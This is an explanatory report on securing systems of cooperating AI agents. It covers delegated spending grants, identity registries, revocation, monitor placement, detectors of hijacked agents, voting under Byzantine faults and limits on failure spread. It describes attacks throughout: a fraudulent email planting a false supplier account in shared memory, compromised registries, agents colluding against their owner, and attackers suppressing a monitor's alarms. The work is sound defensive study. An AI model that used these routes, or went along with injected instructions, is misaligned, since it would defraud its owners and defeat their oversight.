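The mistake in the five grants is easy to miss because each is well within the owner's $5,000, but together they come to $6,000. In Prakash's protocol, a budget limits what one token can spend, and other software has to add up the spending across tokens. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a service that keeps this total. Before it issues a credential for a payment, it reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the overall limit, in a single step that no other request can interrupt. If requests could interrupt that step, the service could treat the same $1,200 as available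 to two requests that arrive together.

A service that reads the register of approved suppliers itself is safe from a false note in the shared memory about who is approved. But if a fraudster has persuaded an employee to add a new supplier to the register, the payment goes through with valid signatures and within every limit, because the chain proves that the owner allowed payments to approved suppliers but can't prove that a supplier deserved approval.

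The wording of the owner's permission can also be the weak point. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "buy office chairs", from limits on resources, such as which accounts an agent may pay. People find tasks easier to describe, but ordinary software enforces resource limits far more reliably. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a model translate the owner's plain instruction into formal rules, which the owner reviews before they take effect. They leave testing the translation's reliability to later work. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who get too many approval requests start granting them unread. The firm should probably save these requests for new suppliers and unusually large orders.

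### Who vouches for the agents

A payment service inside the firm can store the owner's key, but agents that belong to different owners need a way to find out whose key is whose. Chan and colleagues treat this as part of a wider "agent infrastructure". According to the summary in *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), this infrastructure covers attributing actions to someone, shaping how agents interact, and responding when something goes wrong. Another proposal by Chan and colleagues gives each running AI system an identifier linked to its context and its first user.

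SAGA manages identity and permission through a central registry. Users prove who they are, register their agents and write a contact policy for each one, such as "up to ten keys for any email agent at this company". To contact another agent, an agent sends a request to the registry, which checks the policy and releases a one-time key. The two agents use that key to set up a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, then communicate without the registry. The token limits who may contact whom and how often, but it contains no spending limit, so the purchasing firm would still need the chain of grants.

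Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks. It blocked seven, including stolen tokens, impersonation and agents that tried to register copies of themselves. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long and how often the agent used it. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took 28 seconds to six minutes, an increase of under 0.6% in each case.

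The number of requests per token determines much of that cost. For $m$ requests, with a quota of $Q$ per token, the extra time is

$$c(m) = (R + t)\left\lceil \frac{m}{Q} \right\rceil$$

where $R$ is the round trip to the registry and $t$ is the time for the cryptography, about 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds (an illustrative figure), 100 requests cost about 1.6 seconds at ten requests per token and 0.3 seconds at fifty. But at fifty, an attacker who takes over an agent with a fresh token can send five times as many requests before the registry has another chance to refuse.

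A registry also requires a great deal of trust in one operator. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines attacks on SAGA's registry. A compromised registry could admit users without verifying them, leak their email addresses and login details, and issue keys that violate the contact policies. The strongest remedy runs several copies of the registry and acts only when enough of them agree, but this left about 1% of the original throughput for the most common requests. Monitoring the registry's logs kept about 95%, and having agents send it test questions kept about 85%. Either of these seems sensible for most firms, although they detect misconduct rather than prevent it and can't undo a leak of login details. Laws and colleagues also built a mixed version that reserves the slower, stronger protection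 for the most powerful agents.

Decentralised credentials remove the single operator. Under the W3C's standard for decentralised identifiers (DIDs), an agent can use a key to prove that it controls its identifier, and other parties can issue it signed statements, such as "this agent buys for that firm". BlockA2A combined these identifiers with a blockchain, which served as an audit log and ran the programs that decided on access. *BlockA2A* reports that the system defended well against a variety of attacks. The same team's next system, *InterSAGE* (2026), dropped the blockchain, partly so that it could run on small devices and on networks with no outside connection. This weakens Prakash's objection that DIDs need heavy infrastructure. Another of Prakash's objections still holds, which is that a self-certified identifier gives a stranger no reason to trust it, so somebody has to decide which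 issuers to trust.

For agents inside one firm, an ordinary identity service is probably enough. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses token exchange to put the user and the agent in one signed token, and each handoff adds another layer to the record. This design shows that token exchange can record the original chain if the service is set up to do so, although Prakash says it leaves no such record. The service is also easy to set up wrongly, most often by checking the incoming token as if it were meant for the gateway rather than the agent. The main limit is that a supplier's systems won't accept the firm's tokens until the two sides have agreed to recognise each other.

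Goswami's Agentic JWT extends this kind of service to agents that run inside one program. The identity service stores a checksum of each agent's prompt, tools and configuration. A small library recalculates the checksum at run time and requests a token for the current step of the workflow. If someone rewrites the buyer's prompt, the checksum no longer matches and the buyer gets no token. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every threat tested and added less than a millisecond of delay, but leaves the full evaluation to a later paper. The design would not stop the fraudulent email, because the email changes neither the planner's prompt nor its tools. It also depends on a library that runs in the same process as the agent it checks.

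### Standards in late 2026

Standards already exist for the basic parts, and MCP and A2A have adopted some of them. Prakash notes that MCP supports a newer version of OAuth and that A2A supports token exchange. But Prakash also cites a 2025 scan in which the security firm Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers.

Long chains of agents that cross organisations remain an unsolved problem. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace a permission back to the person who gave it. *Overlaying Governance* (June 2026) makes a similar point about OAuth, which was not designed for agents that delegate to other agents.

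Several groups have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. When Prakash reviewed four of them in early 2026, the authorisation section of one contained only the words "TODO Security". Agentic JWT has also been submitted, as *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026). The version of 27 June is "informational", so it is not a candidate for a binding standard, and it expires on 29 December unless replaced. The updated DID standard was further along, having reached the W3C's candidate stage in March.

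Many of these designs follow a principle from NIST, the US standards agency. Its "zero trust" model, which Goswami builds on, calls for checking identity and permission at every request, even when the request comes from inside the network. This is general guidance for computer systems and doesn't specify what a chain of grants between agents should contain.

Payment companies have moved faster, perhaps because they bear some of the losses. *Provable Authority* describes three industry protocols. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's signature covers the contents of the transaction, so an agent can't swap the goods afterwards. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises the checkout, and one from Visa lets merchants verify which agent they're dealing with. A firm that buys from outside suppliers could use one of these for the payment and its own identity service for the earlier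 steps.

### Withdrawing permission

A signature stays valid after the owner changes their mind, so a service that checks only signatures will keep accepting it. Prakash mainly addresses this by having tokens expire within an hour, so that there is seldom anything to revoke. A grant that runs until Friday doesn't fit this rule. If the owner signs it on Monday and an attacker steals the planner's key that evening, the attacker can use the grant for almost four days.

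The firm could keep the permission in its identity service and give the planner a new grant every 15 minutes while the permission stands. A thief who steals one grant can then use it for at most 15 minutes, but purchasing stops if the identity service is down for longer than that. *Provable Authority* goes further and requires a check of the permission's current status each time someone relies on it, so every payment depends on a working connection.

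Withdrawing a grant should also end every grant that depends on it. If the owner cancels the chair order at noon, the buyer still has the planner's unexpired grant for $1,200, and a payment service that checks only that grant would still pay. *OpenID Connect for Agents* gives each step its own identifier, so the service can look up the owner's grant as well as the planner's.

In SAGA, users can block an agent or deactivate their own through the registry. Blocked agents get no new keys, and the limits on their existing tokens restrict what they can still do. But Laws and colleagues showed that a compromised registry can confirm a request to deactivate an agent and then ignore it. The owner should therefore test that a revoked agent really fails to connect. (Emergency revocation during an incident also has to reach many agents at once.)

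### Agents that start other agents

In Prakash's protocol, a parent agent gives a sub-agent limited permissions instead of all its own. The parent creates a new key pair, uses the public key as the sub-agent's name, and signs a grant that covers one task and lasts a few minutes. Nobody has to register the sub-agent, which matters when it exists for less time than registration would take.

A limit on the length of the chain, three handoffs by default, stops sub-agents from delegating indefinitely. It doesn't limit how many sub-agents a single parent may start. If the planner starts ten buyers and gives each a grant of $1,200, every chain is short and every grant is within $5,000, but together the buyers can spend $12,000. The running total at the payment service again protects the firm, and a cap on the number of sub-agents would also help.

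SAGA is stricter and lets only verified people register agents. If an agent copies itself, the copy can't get a new identity, so it has to use its parent's keys and stay within its parent's limits. This keeps an attacker from multiplying identities, but the registry can't distinguish the copy from its parent, so if one misbehaves, the owner has to block both.

### Traceability against privacy

Anyone who reads a complete chain learns a lot about the firm. If the chair supplier received both grants, it would learn that the owner was willing to spend $5,000, which is useful to know before quoting a price. It would also learn who approved the purchase and how the firm organises its agents. Requiring a stated purpose at each handoff, as Prakash's rules do, reveals even more.

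South and colleagues see an advantage here for W3C verifiable credentials, which are signed statements whose holder can disclose some parts and withhold others. The buyer could prove that it may spend $1,200 on this order without revealing the $5,000. In the purchasing example, it is simpler to show the grants only to the payment service, because the supplier needs only the order and the money.

Registries and login services also collect information about who deals with whom. SAGA's registry never reads the agents' messages, but it can see which agents ask to contact each other. *xChk* (2026) reduces tracking across services by showing each one a different identifier for the same agent, so two suppliers can't discover that they share a customer by comparing their records.

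Investigators have the same difficulty as the suppliers. If a hijacked agent cheats five companies under five identifiers, no company can see the pattern alone, and the agent's bad reputation with one doesn't carry over to the next. The identity service could keep the list that links the identifiers and open it only for an investigation. That preserves most of the privacy in normal use, but it makes the list a valuable target for attackers. Agents with different owners would also need to agree on who may ask for it.

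## Monitoring the whole system and checking joint decisions

The payment service can use a chain of grants to check what the buyer may do, but a hijacked agent can still do a lot of damage within its permissions. Catching that damage requires people or software to watch what the agents do together, and how much a monitor can catch depends on where in the system it is placed.

### Where to put the monitors

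A local monitor records what one agent reads, writes and does. A monitor on the purchasing firm's buyer would record an order from the planner for $4,800, below the limit and in the usual form. The record would be detailed, but nothing would look wrong at that step.

In neighbour-based monitoring, software beside each agent keeps a history of the other agents it deals with and lowers its trust in any that start to behave differently. The planner's monitor might detect that the reader, which normally reports prices, has begun to report bank accounts. This needs no central component, but each monitor covers only its own agent's links. Yang and colleagues cite privacy work on pieces of information that are harmless individually but reveal a secret together. If an agent sends each piece to a different neighbour, no neighbour has grounds for suspicion. The method also relies on honest neighbours,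 since a hijacked agent can vouch for an accomplice.

A central monitor collects records from all the agents, the shared memory and the tools, so it can connect the reader's email to the buyer's payment. It often has to work with summaries, because storing every prompt and tool result from hundreds of agents is expensive. A summary may show that the planner read a note at 8:02 but not what the note contained.

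### Joining the logs into one graph

Suppose the firm's mail server, memory software and payment service each keep a log. For the original fraud on route B, the combined log would include these entries.

| Time | Event | Task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 9:14 | Email 88 reaches the reader | Inbox | Outside |
| 3 March, 9:15 | Reader writes note 212 | Inbox | Email 88 |
| 24 March, 8:02 | Planner reads note 212 | Restocking | Note 212 |
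| 24 March, 8:03 | Planner sends order 131 | Restocking | Note 212, stock figures |
| 24 March, 8:04 | Buyer pays $4,800 | Restocking | Order 131 |

Sorting by time puts three weeks of other events between the email and the payment. Grouping by task brings the last three entries together but leaves out the first two, because the reader had finished with its inbox long before the restocking began. Only the provenance in the last column connects the payment to the email.

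Software turns the log into a graph by making each entry a node and drawing an arrow from every item to whatever an agent did with it. An investigator can follow the arrows back from the payment to email 88 in four steps, then forwards from the email to find everything else that may contain the false account number. The memory and message software, not the agents, should write these entries. It should also number each message, because the clocks on different machines differ and timestamps alone can place a reply before its question.

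Yang and colleagues recommend a graph like this to support any claim about how harm spread through a system. It should run from the first event the attacker influenced to the confirmed damage, with arrows for data, control and delegated authority. They add that the graph doesn't prove causation. The arrow from note 212 to order 131 means that the planner's input included the note, but the planner might have placed the same order without it. The firm can test this by running the planner's step again without the note. If the planner still orders the part but uses the old account number, the note redirected the payment but did not cause the purchase.

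Few researchers have built such graphs. Among 20 evaluations that recorded complete traces, Yang and colleagues found one, Agent-BOM, that reported an explicit dependency graph. Jing and colleagues describe recent work on finding the agent, message and step that caused a failure, and note that containing a failure is difficult without this diagnosis.

### Detecting hijacked agents from their conversations

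Software can look for hijacked agents automatically using a simpler graph. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each agent as a node and each communication link as an edge. After every round of conversation, the software converts what the agents have said into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A graph neural network, which updates its description of each node using the node's neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. The software cuts the outgoing links of any agent it flags so that it can no longer influence the others.

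The researchers trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled. They tested it on five models and four network layouts. The attackers argued for wrong answers, passed on instructions hidden in tool results, or spread conclusions drawn from false memories. In one of the worst cases, where DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star-shaped network answered common-sense questions, the share of agents giving wrong answers rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds without the defence, but only to 29% with it.

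A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked on larger groups without retraining. After three rounds in a group of 65, 51% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers without the detector, compared with 12% with it. In a group of 80, the figures were 23% and 2%.

However, the defence made tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku more successful in all four layouts. In the star-shaped network, for example, the attacks affected 17% of agents without the defence and 25% with it. This may be partly because the detector was trained on another model's conversations, although it helped Claude against most of the other attacks. All five models date from 2024, so a firm would need to test the detector on its own agents before relying on it.

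Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't prevent the first infection, because it needs to read what the agents have already said. By the time it flags an attacker, some agents are already compromised. If the buyer has paid by then, cutting the attacker's links won't recover the money.

### Checking a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* checks each message before delivery by simulating its spread. It adds the message to a numerical description of the recipient and passes the result through a graph neural network. Each layer of the network approximates one round of conversation, so the simulation doesn't require running the agents.

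A second network has learned to reconstruct the states that harmless messages produce. It does this less accurately for unfamiliar states, so a large error is a warning sign. The software sets the alarm threshold from the errors in harmless runs:

$$\tau = m + k \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

Here $m$ is the median error, MAD is the median distance of the errors from $m$, and $k$ sets the sensitivity. Medians keep a few odd runs from distorting the threshold. The software flags a message if the error for any agent, or for the system as a whole, is above its threshold. Values of $k$ from 2 to 4 worked best. Lower values produced too many false alarms, and higher ones too many missed attacks.

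The software blocks flagged messages that come from outside the system. If an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, the software deletes it and has the sender write it again. Neither response cuts off an agent, which matters most when that agent is central to the work.

The researchers compared their design with earlier ones, including one by Wang and colleagues, in groups of eight agents with three attack instances. The table shows average attack success across four layouts.

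| Attack | No defence | Wang and colleagues | *SAIGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected prompts | 19.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Instructions in tool results | 54.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| False memories | 51.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 5.4% |

Much of the advantage of the check before delivery is in protecting against false memories. Against injected prompts, the two defences differ by less than one percentage point. The check before delivery also raised the agents' average task accuracy to 90%, compared with 80% with the detector that cuts links and 64% without a defence.

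The simulation seems to contribute less than the paper suggests. In a test on false memories, the full system caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and a version without the simulation still caught 96.7%. The researchers justify the simulation with a trial in which an attack changed no agent's numerical state by more than 3% but changed the combined state by 52%. If they had put the six agents' numbers in one long list, the combined change could not have exceeded 3%, so the gap depends on how they combined the numbers and isn't a measure of harm.

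The design handles only text, so an instruction inside an image could get past it. It has the advantage of learning from harmless runs alone, whereas the detector Wang and colleagues built needs labelled attacks.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Attacks are common in tests like these and rare in ordinary traffic, and this greatly changes how much an alarm is worth. Suppose a large company's agents exchange 200,000 messages a day, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful messages and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the rest. That gives 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. (The figures are illustrative.)

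In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages is harmful, and the monitor flags a share $d$ of the harmful messages and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example it is 1.8%, so a reviewer would go through more than 50 alarms for each real attack.

Now the company adds an independent second check that examines only the flagged messages. It keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. Here is the workload if a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm.

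| | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% | 85 hours |
| Both checks | About 16 | About 50 | 24% | 5.5 hours |

The second arrangement reduces the number of full-time reviewers needed from about eleven to one, but the company now misses about four harmful messages a day instead of two. The improvement depends on the second check having different weaknesses from the first. If both checks run on the same model and the second keeps half of the false alarms, 500 of them remain.

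Published results can look much better than this. On the false-memory test, *SAIGuard* reports that 98.4% of flagged messages were harmful. The test's settings suggest that three in eight messages were attacks, which would put the false-alarm rate at about 1%. At that rate, the company with 200,000 messages would get some 2,000 false alarms a day for 20 true ones. Only 1% of its flagged messages would be harmful, even though the detector would be no worse.

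At this scale, reducing false alarms helps reviewers more than catching a few more attacks. Raising the first monitor's detection rate from 90% to 95% would catch one more harmful message a day, while halving its false alarms would save about 500 reviews. Joined logs also help because a reviewer can examine ten alarms from one task as a single case.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that prompt fatigue, which leads people to approve requests unread, is worse in systems of agents because one operation by five agents can produce five separate approval requests. An attacker can send a dangerous request when reviewers are busiest. If requests are approved automatically after two hours without an answer, an attacker can also send one on Friday evening, and the agents will have acted on it before anyone returns on Monday. The researchers identified these threats with an AI model's help and don't measure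 how often they occur. A simple remedy for the Friday-evening attack is to make the system reject a request when nobody answers.

Some responses don't need a reviewer. Having an agent rewrite a suspicious message takes one more call to its model, so a system can do this even if many alarms are false. Disconnecting an agent is much more disruptive and should require stronger evidence.

A correct alarm is also useless if nobody acts on it, as with the alert that led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

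### Votes and agreement

A system can also require several agents to agree before it acts, so that one hijacked agent can't decide alone. Computer scientists have long studied this kind of agreement, and they call a faulty member Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different members different things. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace this work to a 1982 paper by Lamport and others.

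The classical result is that $n$ members can reliably agree despite $f$ Byzantine ones only if

$$n > 3f$$

Seven members can therefore tolerate two faulty ones but not three, which would take ten members.

When messages can take any length of time to arrive, an honest member can't wait to hear from everyone, because a faulty member may never answer. If three members in a group of seven may be faulty, it has to decide after four answers, three of which could be lies. If only two may be faulty, it can wait for five answers, at least three of which are honest.

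The bound applies when the members must reach agreement among themselves. If trusted software collects all seven votes and counts them, four honest members who vote the same way will outvote three attackers. But this requires a lot of trust in the counting software, and a mistake by one honest member is enough to give the attackers a majority. Signed messages that arrive within a known time can also relax the bound.

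For language models, a bigger problem is that honest members can be persuaded to change their answers. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that agents talking in ordinary language fall outside the threat models behind the classical work. A persuaded agent votes for the attacker's answer just as a hijacked one would, so the number of faulty votes can grow during the discussion. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the majority vote in some well-connected groups without the defence was correct on fewer than half of the common-sense questions after several rounds.

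Recording each agent's vote before the discussion starts would limit this. Discussion can still help, because agents sometimes notice one another's mistakes, as they did in the MESA experiments. A large shift between the first and last votes is a reason for a person to look at what changed.

Votes can be dependent even when no member is faulty. If the purchasing firm had seven honest planners who all relied on note 212, they would satisfy the bound and still send the money to the attacker. The bound concerns whether honest members reach the same decision, not whether their facts are right. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts, retrieval systems and sources as reasons why agreement can overstate the evidence.

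The joined log offers a partial remedy. Before counting votes, software can use the log to trace the evidence behind each one, and treat seven votes that all depend on email 88 as support from a single source. The firm would then need a second source before paying. The planners would still share their model's weaknesses, so two or three checks that work in different ways may well be safer than seven identical planners, and they need fewer model calls.

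Yang and colleagues describe several systems that give more weight to agents with a good record, updating each agent's influence from its past interactions. This works against an agent that is often wrong, but an attacker can behave well for months and then cheat on one large order. Lowering the attacker's weight afterwards limits future damage but leaves the false evidence in memory.

### Limits that hold when detection fails

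Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that observers cannot distinguish some coordination between agents from ordinary traffic. A designer therefore needs limits on permissions and resources that still work when every monitor has failed.

One way to set limits for the whole system is to assume that all the agents are working together against their owner, and to ask what they could do with their combined permissions. In the purchasing firm as it started, they could spend far more than the buyer's limit by placing many orders, because the limit applies to each order separately. If the payment service refuses to pay out more than $10,000 a day in total, the agents can't lose more than that each day, whatever they say to one another.

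The same $10,000 limit would also help the large company, whose two checks miss about four harmful messages a day. If each missed message led to a $4,800 payment, the company would lose about $19,000 a day. The limit would roughly halve that loss, even though it doesn't detect harmful messages.

A system can also cap the computing time an agent uses, the number of sub-agents it starts and the number of outside addresses it contacts. Software outside the agents has to enforce these caps. An honest agent may reach a cap in a busy week, so somebody needs the authority to raise it, and that person becomes a target for attackers.

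Quantity limits do little to protect secrets, because a password fits in one short message that even a strict cap would allow. Keeping confidential data away from any agent that can communicate outside the system, directly or through other agents, protects it better. This can make some tasks impossible, such as answering a customer's question about their own account, unless ordinary software supplies only the record the customer is entitled to see.

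### Central or distributed control

A central monitor gives the fullest view and makes it easier to trace a failure to its source. But if it breaks down, the whole system loses its protection, and an attacker who takes it over can hide alarms or shut down honest agents. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on such attacks, so it is hard to say how large the risk is in practice.

Central monitoring also creates a privacy risk. To follow a message from the inbox to the payment, the monitor may need customer emails, prices, stock levels and the agents' notes. Together these are worth more to a thief than any one agent's records.

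Distributed monitors don't need all the data gathered in one place, and if one fails, the others keep running. But each covers only part of a route, so they have to share information and agree on what to do. If they decide among themselves, the Byzantine bound applies to them too, so they need at least four monitors to tolerate one that sends false information.

A reasonable middle course is to keep the detail near the agents and send short reports to a central coordinator. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) specifies a format for such reports. When a monitor suspects an agent, it marks the agent "under review" and gives a brief reason, such as a suspected prompt injection, but never includes the suspicious content itself. The coordinator compares the report with alerts from other monitors and with the agent's health and current task. It can also question the agent before deciding whether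 to isolate it or return it to normal.

Leaving out the content protects privacy. It also keeps injected instructions away from the coordinator, which matters if the coordinator runs on a language model. But the coordinator then has less evidence to use when two monitors disagree. The firm could keep the full messages in local storage for a few weeks and let an investigator open only those connected to an alarm. For slow attacks such as route B, the storage period must be longer than the delay between the false note and the payment.

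The firm can also separate observation from control by letting the central monitor read the joined log but giving it no power to pay, change permissions or edit memory. An attacker who took over the monitor could read the records and suppress alarms, but couldn't use it to spend money. The limits at the payment service would still work, because they don't depend on the monitor.

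## Stopping the spread of a failure and restoring the system

A daily spending limit caps what a hijacked agent can lose, but the agent can spend that much again the next day, and meanwhile it can mislead the agents it works with. Once a monitor or a person finds the problem, somebody has to stop it from spreading and then undo the damage.

### Responses from mild to severe

The table sets out one reasonable order of response, with the person or software that may start each step.

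| Step | Who or what may start it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow activity | Software | An unusual rate of messages, payments or new sub-agents |
| Cut chosen connections | Software, which then tells a person | An alarm about that connection |
| Quarantine an agent | Software for minor agents, the person on call for central ones | A confirmed harmful action, or two different warning signs |
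| Revoke authority | The person on call, or the service that accepts the credential | Signs that someone has misused a credential |
| Stop the system | Any of several named people, or software once losses reach a set limit | Spread that milder steps have not halted, or harm too serious to wait |
| Trace what remains | An investigator | Logs that the agents could not edit |
| Repair it | Whoever is responsible for the data or account | A trace from the failure to each item |
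| Check the repair | Someone who did not carry it out | Tests of both the damage and the route |
| Restart | A named manager | The results of those tests |

An urgent case can justify skipping steps. If an agent is about to send patient records to a stranger, the service should refuse the agent's credentials at once. Reid and colleagues also want the people who review agents' work to be able to pause it, revoke access to tools, undo pending actions and switch to manual operation, so that reviewers who spot a failure can intervene.

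How much evidence a step needs depends on its cost. If a step costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ when the alarm is true, it pays off on average when the probability $p$ that the alarm is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose that delaying a payment for an hour costs $20 and could save $4,800. An alarm with a 0.5% chance of being true is enough to justify the delay. If stopping all purchasing for a day costs $30,000 and could save $60,000, the chance has to be above 50%. An alarm that is true 24% of the time, as in the earlier example with two checks, justifies the delay but not the stop. (These amounts are illustrative, and nobody knows $L$ precisely during an incident.)

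Quarantine blocks an agent's messages, tool calls and writes to shared memory but keeps a copy of its working state, because restarting the agent would erase evidence of what it had read. Other agents may be waiting for its answers, so the software should notify them that none will come. Otherwise they may wait indefinitely or invent the missing information.

Revoking authority works best at the service that accepts it. If a payment service refuses every grant issued before 10 a.m., nobody has to find the agents that hold those grants, including any sub-agents the operator doesn't know about. But honest agents lose their grants too and need new ones. Reid and colleagues add that a permission change must interrupt tasks already under way, since a long task may have passed its only permission check hours earlier.

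Stopping a lead agent doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agents it started. Reid and colleagues recommend "recursive shutdown", in which the lead agent passes the stop signal to them. This depends on the lead agent working properly, but it may have crashed or been hijacked. Their other proposals are safer in that case: a time limit after which every agent shuts down, and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use.

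### How quickly a failure spreads

Wu and colleagues compare the spread of a failure to an epidemic. One agent goes wrong by itself, others adopt what it sends them, and the spread ends if enough of them correct themselves or someone isolates them. The average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect is

$$R = c \times p$$

where $c$ is the number of agents it contacts in a round and $p$ is now the chance that a contact affects the recipient. With four contacts and a chance of one half, $R$ is 2, so the number of newly affected agents doubles every round. Starting from one agent, the total after $n$ rounds is $1 + R + R^2 + \dots + R^n$.

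If the operator caps contacts at an average of 1.5 a round, $R$ falls to 0.75. Each round then affects fewer agents than the one before, and the expected total never exceeds $1/(1 - 0.75) = 4$.

| Rounds before the response | Four contacts a round | 1.5 contacts a round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 agents | 2.7 agents |
| 5 | 63 agents | 3.3 agents |
| 7 | 255 agents | 3.6 agents |
| No response | Continues to grow | 4 agents |

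Slowing activity comes first because it needs little evidence and gives people time to investigate. If each affected agent passes the failure to an average of 0.75 others, a failure affects four agents on average, including the first. But the total varies widely. If the number of new cases per agent follows a Poisson distribution, nearly half of all failures affect no second agent, and about one in twelve reaches more than ten.

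The calculation assumes a large population in which no agent is contacted twice, so it can give a total of 63 affected agents even for a company that has only 20. In a real group, affected agents increasingly contact others that already have the false belief or instruction, which slows the spread.

It also assumes that an agent passes the failure on for only one round, which can make the result far too optimistic. If affected agents keep spreading the failure every round, the number of affected agents after five rounds is $3^5 = 243$ without the cap and $1.75^5$, or about 16, with it. The cap then only slows the spread, so the operator also has to quarantine or clean the affected agents.

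The one-half in the example is an assumption, but it is within the 40–95% range that Wu and colleagues measured for agents continuing harmful work. However, they did not observe an outbreak spreading from agent to agent by itself.

*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack spreads when cleaned agents can be affected again. With five contacts per agent and a 40% success rate, the figure for the most resistant model, $R$ is 2. If operators clean 5% of affected agents in each cycle, about 95% of all agents eventually remain affected. By the paper's formula, cleaning half of them, a case it also considers, would still leave about 37% affected, and the spread would end only if operators cleaned more than two-thirds per cycle. The percentages are rough because the projection treats all agents as equally connected, but it is still a good reason to close the attack's route before putting cleaned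 agents back to work.

Simulated offices give more direct evidence. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants had separate memories and could not message one another, but their users exchanged documents. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, an attack that started in one document reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight handoffs. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model, so an accidental error would probably spread less. The main version of the attack also needed the assistants to contact an outside service, so blocking unapproved outside connections would stop that version and leave only a weaker one that tends to degrade at each handoff.

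A failure doesn't always spread by doubling. *Colosseum* (2026) had several hostile agents repeat one false claim about a colleague's availability to a group that was scheduling meetings. In most network layouts, belief in the claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of hostile agents. The group's schedule often suffered less, so an operator who watches only the quality of the final result could miss the false belief.

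### Containing failures through topology

An operator can also limit spread by choosing which agents may talk to each other. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five layouts with six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of which argued for wrong answers. The table gives the accuracy of the other five agents.

| Layout | Facts, at the start | Facts, after ten rounds | Maths, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
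| Chain | 93.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Ring | 93.9% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Tree | 93.9% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Star | 95.0% | 66.8% | 84.8% |
| Every agent linked to every other | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that less connected systems are safer. The chain did best on facts, but the fully connected group came second and did best on maths. With more attackers, it lost its advantage on maths, and accuracy fell from 89% with no attackers to 44% with five. This is probably because extra links help honest agents correct a single liar but also expose them to every other liar in the group.

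The content of the attack mattered as well as the layout. When the attacker argued for prejudiced statements instead of false facts, the other agents identified the prejudice almost every time, so $p$ in the calculation was close to zero and limiting contacts would have helped very little.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, got a different result because they studied accidents instead of attacks. In each round, every agent had a fixed chance of giving a random answer. They measured resilience as the average accuracy across all error rates, divided by the accuracy without errors. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. On maths problems, for layouts their method designed, it rose from about 0.81 with ten agents to 0.85 with twenty, but tripling the links among ten agents made no real difference.

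Random answers rarely agree with one another, so a majority can outvote them. But an attacker repeats the same wrong answer and gives reasons for it. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. It also fits the earlier MESA experiments, in which extra links helped agents notice contradictions.

No general ranking of layouts seems safe to rely on. *Architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post about experiments with several system designs, reports that the same design choice could have opposite effects in different environments, and that the researchers could not fully explain why. They recommend testing each system. A practical compromise is to keep links that help agents correct mistakes in normal work, and to decide in advance which ones to cut when an attack is suspected. The purchasing firm could let its reader answer the planner's questions but block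 everything the reader sends without being asked.

### Circuit breakers and the 2010 Flash Crash

A circuit breaker automatically slows or halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Stock markets have used such rules the longest. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, which had already fallen by about 4%, dropped another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. During the fall, an automatic rule paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. US regulators later found that prices steadied once trading resumed. The rule for halting the whole stock market was not triggered, because its lowest threshold was a 10% fall.

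Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Under the present rules, a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. For large companies, the band is normally 5% either side of the recent average price. The whole market halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

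These halts can push prices towards the threshold that triggers them, because traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 with thresholds of 5% and 7%. On two of its first four trading days, the market hit the lower threshold, reopened after 15 minutes and reached the higher one within minutes. Regulators then suspended the rule. The thresholds were unusually close together and investors had other reasons to sell, so the episode doesn't show how much of the fall the breaker caused.

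The US experience in March 2020 was better. The 7% rule halted trading on four days, and an industry working group, whose members included the exchanges that run the system, concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Pauses in single shares have caused different problems. On 24 August 2015, the US market had nearly 1,300 such pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, and traders struggled to price funds when some of the shares inside them were not trading.

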